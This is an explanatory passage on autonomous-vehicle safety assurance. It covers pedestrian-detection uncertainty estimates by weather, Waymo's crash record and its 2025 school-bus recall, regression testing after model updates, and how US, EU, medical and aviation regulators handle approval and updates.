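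E = (r + aW)/(r + s + W) and u = W/(r + s + W),

where a is the starting guess, here 50%, and W is the weight given to that guess, here 2. With no data, E is 50% and u is 100%. As data accumulate, u falls towards zero.

The researchers trained a recent YOLO detector on a large collection of American driving images and applied the method to the labelled people in its validation set. They counted each person the detector found as a success.

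| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated success rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.01% |
| Clear, day | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.05% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.5% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 8.3% |

The pooled estimate looks precise but doesn't show the result for foggy conditions. Herd and colleagues also combine the separate estimates, weighting each by how often its situation occurs. This gives the same 65.3%, but with 21 times the uncertainty, because it accounts for situations with little data and for doubt about those frequencies.

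They recommend improving the model where the success rate is clearly too low, and collecting more data where it looks adequate but uncertain. They put fog at dawn in the second group, which seems too lenient. Even with 22 cases, the formula's 95% interval runs only from about 10% to 44%, so a team already has good reason to exclude such fog while it collects more data.

When the car isn't sure which situation it is in, the method divides each result among the possible situations according to their probabilities. If the car assigns 80% to fog and 20% to clear air, a miss adds 0.8 to the failures in fog and 0.2 to those in clear air. Wrong weather labels can badly distort the estimates. If the car misclassifies 5% of the clear daytime cases as fog at dawn, that adds about 212 cases, of which the detector got 65% right. The estimated success rate in fog rises from 25% to 61%, and the uncertainty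 falls from 8.3% to 0.8%. The formula from Herd and colleagues therefore gives a badly wrong estimate with little uncertainty here, although they conclude from their own test that such mistakes mainly blur the differences between situations and don't lead to overconfidence.

CUBICS also requires a record of whether each output was right. The researchers tested it on labelled validation images and in a simulation with known failure rates. In a fleet, the labels would have to come from people, other sensors or later frames, which may miss the same pedestrians as the detector. The researchers have not yet tested the method on fleet data with this labelling problem.

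### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has published more about its crash rates than most companies. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports Waymo's claim that, in the cities where it operates, its cars have 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes with injuries to pedestrians than human drivers. NPR adds that analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI also support the view that the cars are safer.

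Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published a peer-reviewed comparison of Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. Over 56.7 million driverless miles up to January of that year, they found 92% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians. They took Waymo's crashes from its mandatory reports to NHTSA and the human drivers' crashes mainly from police records in the same areas. They adjusted the human rate for the streets on which Waymo drives and for injuries not reported to the police.

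The differences are large enough that moderate errors in these adjustments would not reverse them. There is still room for doubt, partly because the company's own staff chose the method. The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars without automatic brakes, so it is a lower standard than an attentive driver in a new car. The miles also come from many software versions, and good results from an old version are weaker evidence about the current one.

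The record provides the least evidence about deaths. NHTSA says that Waymo passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and was adding about 2 million a week. At the average American rate, human drivers would have caused about one death over 100 million miles, which is too few for a useful comparison.

A crash in January 2026 shows how much a safety claim can depend on its benchmark. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reports that a Waymo car hit a girl who ran out from behind a double-parked car near her school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that according to its model an attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph. If so, the impact had less than a fifth of the energy it would have had with a human driving. But the comparison assumes that the human would have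 approached at the same speed, and a careful driver might have gone more slowly near a school at drop-off time. NHTSA's investigation covers how the cars are meant to behave in such places.

### The school-bus recall

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them.

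| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases the first software version covered by the later recall |
| September 2025 | An Atlanta television station shows a Waymo car driving around a school bus |
| 17 October 2025 | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 5 November 2025 | Waymo releases the first version outside the recall |
| 17 November 2025 | Waymo finishes updating its fleet |
| 10 December 2025 | Waymo notifies NHTSA of a recall of 3,067 vehicles |
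| 12 January 2026 | Another incident occurs in Austin, Texas |
| November 2026 | NHTSA announces an inquiry into whether the recall worked |

**Detection.** Outsiders made the problem public. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the opening document of its investigation, cites media reports as the prompt. The Austin school district collected its cases from cameras on the buses and had counted 19 by November, including one in which a student was still in the road. Waymo could in principle have found these cases itself without labels. A car that stops for a bus and then moves off has usually recorded the bus, so a simple search for cars that moved before the stop arm folded back should have found many of them.

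**Cause.** According to recall documents quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, Waymo had designed its software not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. While a car was waiting, the software could determine that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the path. Two sensible rules conflicted, and better detection of buses would not have prevented this. Abbaspour and colleagues warn that a function with a low risk rating under ISO 26262 can still cause a hazard when nothing has malfunctioned. The hazard from a rule against holding up other vehicles could easily be overlooked in this way, although Waymo has not said how it rated this rule.

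In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, Waymo states that no collisions resulted and that the cars could still detect and avoid people while passing the buses. That ability lowers the risk but does not remove it, since a child can step out from behind a bus too late for any car to stop.

Waymo's safety chief told KSAT in *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) that the updates had made the cars better than human drivers in this respect, but the district disagreed. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that the district listed at least five violations after Waymo first assured it of a fix. By late January, the district's count had reached 23. The NTSB, the federal body that investigates transport accidents, is examining the 12 January incident and similar ones in Austin.

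The Austin figures suggest that the update reduced violations but didn't eliminate them. There were about six a month before it and two a month after it, though the later period included the Christmas holidays. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports a less favourable finding: in November 2026, NHTSA said that most of the incidents had happened after the fix. The public counts from Austin and Atlanta up to January don't show this, so NHTSA probably knows of many later or additional cases. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but schools close in summer, and the police can cite a car only if somebody records the violation.

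None of this would appear in a table of injury crashes, because nobody was hurt. The rate per mile also looks tiny, since Austin and Atlanta reported about 25 cases in the three months or so before the recall, while the whole fleet drove roughly 26 million miles. The rate should instead be calculated per encounter with a stopped school bus. Waymo says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week. If 3,000 a week had been stopped with their lights flashing, the cars would have illegally passed about one in 1,600, or a higher share if the cameras missed some cases.

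Other recalls have also concerned particular situations. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), on faster roads Waymo's cars might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers cars that drove at speed through motorway construction zones. Six months after the flood recall, cars got stuck on flooded streets in San Francisco, though it isn't clear whether the same fault was the cause.

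### What to retest after a change

The recall covers software from the 20 August release onwards, which suggests that an update introduced the fault or made it more common. Such a change is called a regression. There may also have been an older cause, because The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) describes six cases since May, before that release.

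Regressions are hard to avoid in a neural network because all its outputs depend on shared parameters. Retraining with added images of wheelchair users may change how the network responds to cyclists. The new images also alter the mix of classes. Other parts of the car may depend on the old network's behavior, such as its confidence levels or how long its misses lasted.

A new model can have a better average score and still regress on some inputs. If the old detector gets 250 of 10,000 test images wrong and the new one gets 200 wrong, the new one may have corrected 120 errors and made 70 new ones. The team should look at those 70 images before release.

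| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New training images or corrected labels | Every group and condition, with an image-by-image comparison of old and new errors |
| Any retraining | Confidence threshold, calibration and monitor, which the team had fitted to the old network's scores |
| New camera or processor | Image quality, processing time and detection distance on a test track |
| Wider operating domain | Hazards, requirements, data and every later stage |
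| New driving rule | Its effect in combination with every other rule that can stop or start the car |

The team also needs new verification data from time to time, because images it has used to choose between versions no longer give an independent test.

Many companies first release an update to a small part of the fleet. This reveals common faults quickly but not rare ones. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs in one of 1,500 encounters with stopped buses, a company needs about 4,500 encounters. At the assumed 3,000 a week, the whole fleet would need ten days, but 1% of the fleet would need almost three years. For faults this rare, it is better to replay every recorded encounter with the new software and stage more on a test track with a real bus. The company should also keep the previous version ready so it can withdraw the update at once, unless the old version has a worse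 fault.

### What regulators require

Under American federal law, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. NHTSA told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that it does not approve new technologies or vehicle systems in advance. It investigates possible defects afterwards, and manufacturers must recall vehicles with safety defects. Since 2021, NHTSA has also required companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles. This requirement does not cover a car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone, which helps explain why bus cameras and journalists mattered so much.

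Europe requires approval before sale. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that keep their lane without constant supervision by the driver. The EU's Regulation 2022/1426, on the approval of fully automated vehicles, requires the maker to show how it manages safety throughout the vehicle's life and to report on safety in operation. The UN's vehicle forum scheduled a vote for June 2026 on a broader regulation for automated driving, whose drafts require a safety case, an audit of the maker's safety management and monitoring in service. Approval gives a second group of people a chance to find weaknesses. But they see the same test results as the maker and could also miss a conflict between two rules in a rare situation, so the duty to monitor matters as much as the approval.

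Medical regulators have a more developed way to handle updates. The US Food and Drug Administration lets the maker of an AI-enabled device submit a predetermined change control plan, which lists the changes the maker expects to make, the tests each new version must pass, and the risks. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the maker can release the updates it covers without a new application. A plan for SMIRK might allow retraining on more daylight images if the miss rate did not rise for any group of pedestrians, while an extension to night driving would need a new review. Such plans work best for changes the maker can foresee, and may not cover an urgent fix for an unexpected fault, like the one for school buses.

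Aviation is stricter. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance on "learning assurance" asks applicants to justify and document each step from the data requirements to the trained model and its behaviour on the aircraft's computer. The guidance is written for models that stay fixed in service, which rules out test-time adaptation. An airline can accept months of review for an update to a runway detector, but a robotaxi company that has just learned that its cars drive past school buses can't leave them on the road unchanged for that long. It can keep them away from schools at drop-off and pick-up times until it has tested the fix, as the Austin school district asked Waymo to do.
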